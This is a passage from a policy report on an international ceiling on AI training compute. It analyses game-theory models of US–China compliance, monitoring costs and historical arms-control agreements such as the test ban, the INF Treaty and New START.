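MIRI proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP partly because no one knows how much training compute is dangerous. Scaling laws, the formulas that developers use to plan large runs, predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but not how much compute it takes to produce an automated AI researcher or a superintelligence. They also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI thinks existing models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. It notes that companies can no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI therefore concludes that the limit should be well below today's frontier. It calls its number a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins.

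If progress continues at a factor of g a year, each tenfold cut in the ceiling also delays a given capability by 1 ÷ log10(g) years. That is about 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6 and 10 months if g is 16.

The argument for a higher ceiling is that gaining these months with a lower one has serious drawbacks. MIRI accepts that too low a ceiling would give up a great deal of useful AI and be harder to police, but gives the second point little weight. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a ceiling at that level would restrict universities and small companies as well as the few frontier developers. A ceiling near the frontier would affect only those few developers, but it would leave almost no margin, so any progress in methods would allow models more capable than today's from the first year.

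Delay makes the low ceiling less practical. When MIRI proposed 10^24 FLOP in late 2025, it expected an agreement to take effect within one or two years. If one took effect at the end of 2030 and training efficiency had tripled each year, each FLOP would be as effective as 243 FLOP were in late 2025. Keeping the original margin would then require a ceiling of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring of training would start under MIRI's draft.

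## Game theory: when two rivals would keep to a ceiling

A government that can lower its ceiling, check declared sites and count chips must still judge whether its rival will hold back too. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might continue. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which two states can want the same deal but each doubts that the other will keep it.

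Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show the conditions under which two self-interested states would keep to a limit. It cannot establish how likely those conditions are, because they depend on how much each government values survival, power and money, which nobody has measured.

### The two-country dilemma

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the problem numerically in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, one country leads the other in AI by six months. Each can pause or advance, and the table shows what each outcome is worth to both countries.

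| | The follower pauses | The follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **The leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Without inspections, therefore, both advance and get 1.0 each.

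The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that achieves it.

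*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses a similar game. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AI able to replace people at most economic and military tasks. When being first is worth more than the perceived risks, both tend to speed up. When the risks seem larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

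### How perceived danger changes the game

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, racing towards it makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer to hold back, as long as its rival does too.

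A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates where one game turns into the other. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If a joint pause counts as zero, advancing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when:

p > W ÷ (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Above it, neither side gains by cheating on a rival that has paused, but each would still race if the other did. Gan's payoffs have a similar threshold. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe from a lone advance at 20%, but if it were above 34%, advancing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 from a joint pause.

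Above that threshold, inspectors would have an easier job, because they would only need to reassure two governments that already wanted to comply. But the essay's evidence that decision-makers are this worried comes mostly from the heads of AI companies rather than from the governments that would have to sign the treaty.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing, with a 15% risk of losing control, and a moratorium with none. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give three ranges:

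- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, and trust decides between them.
- Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

A state that is well ahead may pause out of caution while its rival races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader's restraint is therefore not enough to bring the follower into an agreement.

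Roussel and his co-authors argue that perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and the creation of AI safety institutes. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows growing concern, but not how either government would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

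In Gan's model, the two countries can agree to a pause and pay for monitoring. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a secret advance, and w the response window, the number of months in which the other side can still act before it loses its position. The chance that a breakout goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−mw). If it succeeds, the cheat gets 3.2. If monitoring exposes it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. On average, cheating is worth:

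3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

To deter a breakout, this must be no more than the 2.5 from complying, which means:

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

With a 12-month window, monitoring must yield at least 0.032 findings a month to deter a breakout. At that rate, exposing one would take 31 months on average.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the countries would accept. A joint pause gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months. Deterrence requires this much monitoring when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, deterrence requires more monitoring than either country would accept, and both would rather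 race.

To deter a breakout, monitoring needs only a 32% chance of exposing it in time, because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails. A government would probably want much better odds. Exposing 90% of breakouts in time would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. Both would agree to that only if the cost of monitoring fell by more than 70%.

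The threat to restart must also be believable. It is in the example, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. But the model shows only that compliance can be stable. A joint race is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither country could do better by changing course alone, so two governments that expect each other to race could still do so.

### Why time runs against the agreement

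The response window shrinks during the pause. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, twice its six-month lag. Gan attributes this to diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, which at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. As the follower catches up, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

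That research speeds up as chip stocks grow. Gan assumes that stocks double every six months and that quadrupling the compute doubles the pace of research, so a secret project's research capacity doubles every year. After one year of compliance, a secret project would need 8.6 months to catch up. After two years, it would need 5.7. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of compliance. From then on, neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter the follower, even though both have complied and the gap between their models has not changed.

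A fixed inspection standard would fail for the same reason. If the treaty required inspectors to detect a breakout within a year, they could meet the standard by finding one ten months after it began. That would be soon enough for a breakout that began at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late for one that began in month 12.

All this assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and this clock would matter much less. The model therefore applies best when a state could use a temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage.

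Gan also models a pause in all research that advances capability, which is stricter than a ceiling on training runs. The frontier would keep moving under a ceiling, so the exact number of months does not apply. The basic problem remains, because a violator with more chips can complete a forbidden run sooner.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
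|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chip stocks double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Equal compute and capability, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

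The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. In a longer pause, the agreement would end at about month 36 under Gan's equations, well short of the five years that Plan A envisages. At double the cost, the countries would never sign. Technical work on cheap verification is therefore more important than its small funding suggests.

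Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe during a three-year joint pause falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applied to the 10% risk in the example, that reduction raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and more to spend on monitoring, which adds more than six months to the agreement.

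Agreements between near-equals are harder. A follower with the leader's compute would do its own research instead of relying on diffusion, and could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. An American government that believed its lead was shrinking would therefore have reason to seek an agreement early. But the leader's advantage can also be too large. If the leader expected a race to give it more than half of the control, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating.

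Perceived danger can move the date in either direction. In the underlying scenario, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, much higher than in the example. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout early would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the threat is believable immediately, but the countries gain so little from a pause that cooperation ends almost at once. Fear of AI therefore helps an agreement only if each party is still willing to race when the other cheats.

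These dates do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan says his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is equally hypothetical. That cost also leaves out the security risks of openness, which past arms agreements show can be decisive. Changing one assumption can move the date from month 18.9 to never. The direction of each effect is more reliable. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response make a treaty easier to sustain under almost any payoffs that produce the dilemma, and faster chip growth makes it harder.

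### What freezing chip stocks would change

The deadline exists because chip stocks in the model keep growing throughout the pause. Gan does not work through the case where stocks are frozen, but his equations imply that the follower would then need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. The required monitoring would stay the same from year to year, and an agreement worth keeping at the start would remain worth keeping if nothing else changed.

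Neither a ceiling on training runs alone nor Plan A freezes chip stocks, so the deadline remains under both. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would postpone it. Under the hardwired pause, the response window would even grow as existing chips wore out.

Algorithmic progress would shorten the window even with a freeze, and hidden chips would stop shrinking as a share of the total. A freeze would also limit the business of running finished models for customers, which uses the same chips and which the agreement is otherwise meant to leave alone. Negotiators would have to weigh that limit against the benefit of a longer-lasting deal.

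### Not knowing where the rival stands

In Gan's model, the two countries know how far apart they are, but real governments would be less sure. In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one of the first formal models of an AI race, which suggested that knowing a rival's progress could make the race more dangerous, because teams cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how safety choices depend on what countries know about each other's capabilities and on how decisive winning is.

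Roussel and colleagues draw on both studies and likewise find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser. They also find that states are more willing to pause when they are uncertain whether superintelligence can be built. In their evenly matched example, doubling this uncertainty cuts the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. They expect uncertainty about which state is ahead to have a similar effect, but have not modelled it.

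These results don't necessarily count against inspections, because a state needs to know whether its rival is complying more than it needs to know exactly how advanced the rival's models are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show why hidden progress is a problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two companies, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each company can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research.

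Whether the two companies race or slow down together depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum development speed. If the average danger of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.0. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

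Fudenberg and Koh then let companies keep new models secret for a time before releasing them. A company that breaks its word can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, the slowdown holds only if the secrecy period is short enough. Developers already use models internally before releasing them, so a treaty that checked only released models would still let a company build a lead in secret.

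Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), adds distrust. Each company suspects that the other may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast monitoring removes this problem. A treaty could also reduce it by setting one start date for both countries and having inspectors confirm both pauses on the same day.

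### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals may restrain each other without any agreement. A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so it will disable a threatening project before the project succeeds. Since each side expects this, neither tries to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

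The methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff could arise by default and lists precedents, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it.

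Deterrence by sabotage does not require inspectors, but it does require each state to know about the other's projects, which is a serious weakness. A state cannot disable a data centre that its intelligence services have not found, so hidden sites are as much of a problem for deterrence as for a treaty. Without an agreed limit, each government would also have to guess how large a training run would provoke an attack.

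*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also objects that better security and surveillance may make AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly or through cyberattacks. Each side could then threaten only missile strikes, which could start a war between nuclear powers. A government might go ahead with a training run because it doubts that its rival would risk war to stop it.

Even if it worked, MAIM would not be a verified ceiling, because neither state would have accepted a limit or admitted an inspector. The threat of sabotage could still support a treaty. Suppose that in Gan's example a country caught cheating lost its project to sabotage and ended up with 0.6 instead of 1.0. The shortest workable response window would fall from 6.9 to about 5.6 months, and cooperation would last until about month 24 instead of month 18.9. The gain would disappear if fear of sabotage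 led either country to hide its data centres from the inspectors.

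## The historical record: how past arms agreements were reached and checked

Rival governments have faced the choice in Gan's model before, over battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and poison gas. Their agreements show what states have accepted and how long it took them, but not whether the United States and China would accept the same for AI, because no earlier treaty limited anything much like a training run.

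### How long agreements took

The table covers eight agreements and one famous failure. "First serious proposal" means the first formal proposal by a government for roughly the limits that the parties later accepted.

| Agreement and what it limited | First serious proposal | Signed | In force | First inspection | Years to signature | Years from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (large warships) | Nov 1921 | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 | None | 0.2 | 1.5 |
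| Baruch Plan (all nuclear weapons) | June 1946 | Never | Never | None | – | – |
| Limited Test Ban (nuclear tests above ground) | May 1955 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | None | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Oct 1958 | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | None | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
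| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | Apr 1983 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | None, states report figures | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Apr 1984 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | June 1997 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | Apr 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Apr 2011 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

There are four years between the end of 2026 and the deadline for a verified ceiling. The past agreements took a median of just over five years from proposal to signature, and a median of 1.4 years from signature to entry into force. Only four of them had inspections. Going from proposal to inspection took two years for New START, about six and a half for the INF Treaty, and more than 13 for each of the other two.

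New START was negotiated quickly because it replaced START I, which had expired only months earlier. American and Russian inspectors had already been visiting each other's bases for about 15 years. A ceiling on training compute has no such predecessor.

The intervals depend on which event counts as the start of negotiations. Counting from a Soviet-bloc draft of 1972 would add 12 years to the chemical weapons case. Counting from March 1985, when the INF talks resumed after collapsing in 1983, shortens the INF case. From that date, the two governments took less than three years to sign and 3.3 years to begin inspections. If the United States and China matched that pace, they could start serious talks as late as September 2027 and still meet the deadline.

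They would also need to sign early enough for inspections to begin by the end of 2030. Inspections began less than seven months after signature under the INF Treaty and about a year after it under New START. At those speeds, the deadline for signing a ceiling would fall between the end of 2029 and early June 2030. But missile inspectors mostly counted and measured large objects, and some of the equipment for checking chips does not yet exist.

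Inspections can also stop before a treaty ends. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in 2021, without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, nobody had inspected a base under it for almost six years. A ceiling whose inspections stopped in the same way would drop from Level 4 to Level 3 while remaining legally in force.

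### From the Cuban missile crisis to the test ban

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders and signed a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history from the American diplomats' association AFSA, credits the crisis with prompting the first real push for nuclear arms control.

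Both agreements drew on earlier ideas. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, in April 1962 the United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government, and in July, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union proposed something similar. Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament that had little chance of success. In December, the United States suggested taking such measures separately, and the two sides signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

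The test ban had taken much longer to prepare. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* traces it to a Soviet proposal of May 1955, made after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships. Negotiators then met almost continuously in Geneva for more than three years.

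During those talks, the three negotiating powers stopped testing for nearly three years without any agreement on inspections. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks. A voluntary pause in AI training could end as abruptly.

Underground tests were the main obstacle to a complete ban. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The Soviets had also sought a veto over the monitoring system's operations, while the Americans wanted fact-finding to be as automatic as possible. MIRI's draft would give both the United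 States and China a similar veto over challenge inspections.

A partial ban avoided the problem of inspections. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in September 1961, and that Moscow refused. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered to accept a few inspections, then withdrew that offer in July 1963 and proposed a partial ban himself. He told the American delegation that even a single inspection would help spies. The negotiators agreed on a text in ten days, and the treaty entered into force 11 weeks later.

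The crisis therefore made both governments more willing to accept a ban they had discussed for years, but it did not make the Soviet Union accept inspectors. A similar crisis over AI could produce a quick agreement on whatever each side can already see from outside, such as the number of very large data centres. Satellites cannot show what the chips inside are computing, so a ceiling on training runs is more like the ban on underground tests, which the two powers left out of their agreement.

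To win the military chiefs' support, Kennedy also promised an extensive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The treaty reduced fallout, but it also reduced public pressure for a full ban. States did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and it is still not in force. A weak AI agreement might likewise reduce pressure for a stronger one.

The superpowers may have had motives for arms control besides fear of war. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used it partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. France and China refused to sign the test ban, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If Cameron is right, a ceiling that kept other states from catching up might appeal more to the United States and China, but the other states would have little reason to join.

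### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons while it was still the only country that had them. Bernard Baruch presented its plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would have wide powers of inspection. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

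Baruch's plan was a considerably harsher version of an earlier American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. That report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the steps. It proposed that states first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and then work out the controls.

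Each order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed the world's only nuclear weapons in return for a promise it could not check. Negotiations dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

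A ceiling on training compute would have a similar problem with the leader's advantage. American developers would have to stop at the limit while Chinese developers caught up, so the United States would lose a lead that MIRI puts at about six months. China would worry that if the agreement collapsed, American companies, which own most of the world's AI chips, could resume training on a larger scale.

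The order of the steps should be easier to settle than in 1946. Both countries already have advanced AI companies, and neither would have to destroy its existing models. They could have inspectors in place before a common start date, so that neither had to stop first. This would remove the risk of giving up something valuable before seeing whether the other side complied, though it would not compensate the United States for its lost lead.

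In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn, based on this period, that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can gain wide support, but some of it may be weak or cynical. A government can endorse a plan because it expects its rival to refuse. A public American or Chinese offer of a ceiling would therefore be weaker evidence of sincere support than an offer that included access to the proposer's own data centres.

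The destruction of two cities had also made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious by the time Baruch presented his plan, yet the two governments still could not agree. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that a future technology may cause no such visible harm in advance. None of the AI incidents of 2026 was remotely comparable to the bombings.

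### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom reach arms agreements because the access needed to verify compliance can also reveal what an enemy needs to know to attack a state or outbuild it. An arms race is expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it.

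Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability τ. Let G be what the first state gains by arming successfully, compared with what it would have after being caught and punished, and let S be the total value that the two states gain from having a deal. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, a deal can deter cheating if:

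[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward for compliance that the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the cheat's expected gain. For example, if S is 1, G is 5, k is 0.1 and an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the other state must notice at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, it must notice almost nine-tenths. A technology that allows a quick breakout therefore needs much closer monitoring.

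Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to meet this condition. If they are not, the state must admit inspectors, and the inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if one side can safely give enough access to reassure the other. The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military value except whether the state was arming.

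Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of cases:

- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.
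- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had left.
- During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Similar talks led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space.

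The INF Treaty is the most useful of these cases for AI. Its missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. The United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept this at its own sites. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections but protected the most sensitive places. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

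The re-running method that MIRI's Cankaya proposes serves the same purpose as that sensor. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, an AI agreement depends more on whether such devices work than on greater trust. Their theory also explains the appeal of the hardwired pause. They note that the interwar powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that the economic loss might have been too great. A ban on making chips that can train models is a milder version of the same solution.

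This evidence has limits. The three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries, but that does not mean fear of exposure caused 40% of all failures. Politics also changed between the two rounds of INF talks. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, perhaps because the leaders already wanted a deal. Better inspection methods probably helped, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the change of leadership in Moscow.

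### What nuclear inspectors have achieved

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker, who later led the RAND study of the six layers of verification, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: agreements against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failures, and the few known attempts at serious violations under those systems were discovered.

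Nuclear inspectors have done much better at monitoring declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. No state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under those safeguards, and the agency failed to notice. Iraq came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The outside world discovered how close only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

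The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected national intelligence services to find any secret sites. After 1991, states gave inspectors wider powers through a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. Its record is short, and it is largely untested because no state is known to have built a secret nuclear fuel plant while under it. For 2021, the agency had still not finished assessing 60 of the 132 states with both agreements for undeclared material or activities.

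The nuclear record thus supports the technical studies of AI verification, which suggest that checking declared data centres would be easier than finding hidden chips. It also suggests that an AI agreement should, from the start, give inspectors the right to visit suspected sites. States took about 25 years to add that right to the nuclear system, which would be far too long for an AI agreement.

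Baker compares each likely obstacle to AI verification with what states have accepted in nuclear agreements. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. States let inspectors and cameras operate near centrifuges whose designs were secret. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as the nuclear safeguards states have accepted, or less. He argues that, with preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those governments have already overcome.

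The argument depends heavily on that preparation. Engineers would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them. Governments would also need a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. For AI, the first stage could be a shared reporting threshold with a few inspections. It would probably have to begin within a year or two to leave time for a verified ceiling by the end of 2030.

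Baker disagrees with Coe and Vaynman less than their conclusions suggest. Both papers hold that states accept inspections when the inspection methods protect enough of their secrets. Baker shows that such methods have worked, but mostly in treaties that states had already decided to sign. Coe and Vaynman also count talks that failed. Baker concedes, too, that governments may tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they see the danger as a lower priority.

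Enforcement also requires a response once a violation is detected. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this claim, since the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. In Gan's model, a state has less than a year to respond to a breakout, so a five-year delay would make even perfect detection useless.

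### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most past agreements limited things with little or no commercial use, such as intermediate-range missiles. AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn large sums from more capable models. The Montreal Protocol restricted a profitable industry, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and rich countries later helped poorer ones pay for the change. A developer's only equivalent substitute for a larger training run is better methods, which would weaken the ceiling.

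Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear power shares materials and equipment with nuclear weapons, but inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium. The same AI model can write software for a bank or help plan a cyberattack. A ceiling avoids this problem by limiting every large training run regardless of purpose, but this restricts far more harmless activity than a missile treaty does.

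AI also changes much faster than the weapons covered by earlier agreements. A battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond, while a training run takes months. Nuclear inspectors still use 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount needed for one bomb. Critics think the true figure is several times smaller, but physics sets a fixed minimum. The compute needed for a given AI capability, however, may fall by a factor of 6 to 10 every year. If a compute treaty took eight years to negotiate, as the test ban did, its limit could be obsolete before anyone signed it.

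Private companies rather than armed forces own most of the equipment used to train AI, but there is precedent for inspecting private industry. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants, and international nuclear inspectors visit commercial power stations. In the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers offered to accept inspections of their own civilian plants so that other countries' industries would not be at a disadvantage. American and Chinese companies could ask for equal treatment too. But chemical and nuclear companies mostly had to prove that they were not making weapons, whereas AI developers would have to give up a main line of their business.

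Some differences favour a ceiling. Chip production is far more concentrated than chemical production, and large training runs need sites that are hard to hide. An agreement could also begin with two states, while the Chemical Weapons Convention could not take effect until 65 countries had ratified it. That is one reason the INF Treaty and New START are better guides to timing.

### What nine cases can say about the odds

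Only one of the nine proposals, New START, led to inspections within four years, which gives a simple base rate of 11%. If the cases are treated as independent draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 48%, too wide to be of much use. Excluding New START leaves none out of eight, and the upper end of the interval is still 37%. Dating the INF proposal from 1985 instead would raise the original rate to two in nine, or 22%.

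The cases are not independent. New START reused the methods of START I, which had built on the INF Treaty, and Washington and Moscow negotiated most of the nuclear agreements. The list also consists of well-known cases and leaves out many proposals that governments rejected without serious talks, so it probably makes agreement look more likely than it was. But some of the long delays came from disputes that would not arise in AI talks, such as the one over linking a test ban to general disarmament.

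The rate also applies only once a government has made a serious proposal. Estimating the likelihood of a verified ceiling therefore requires multiplying the rate by the chance that the United States or China will make such a proposal in time. There is no historical figure for that chance, which depends on what the two governments now want.

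## The conduct of governments and companies: what the United States and China have accepted so far

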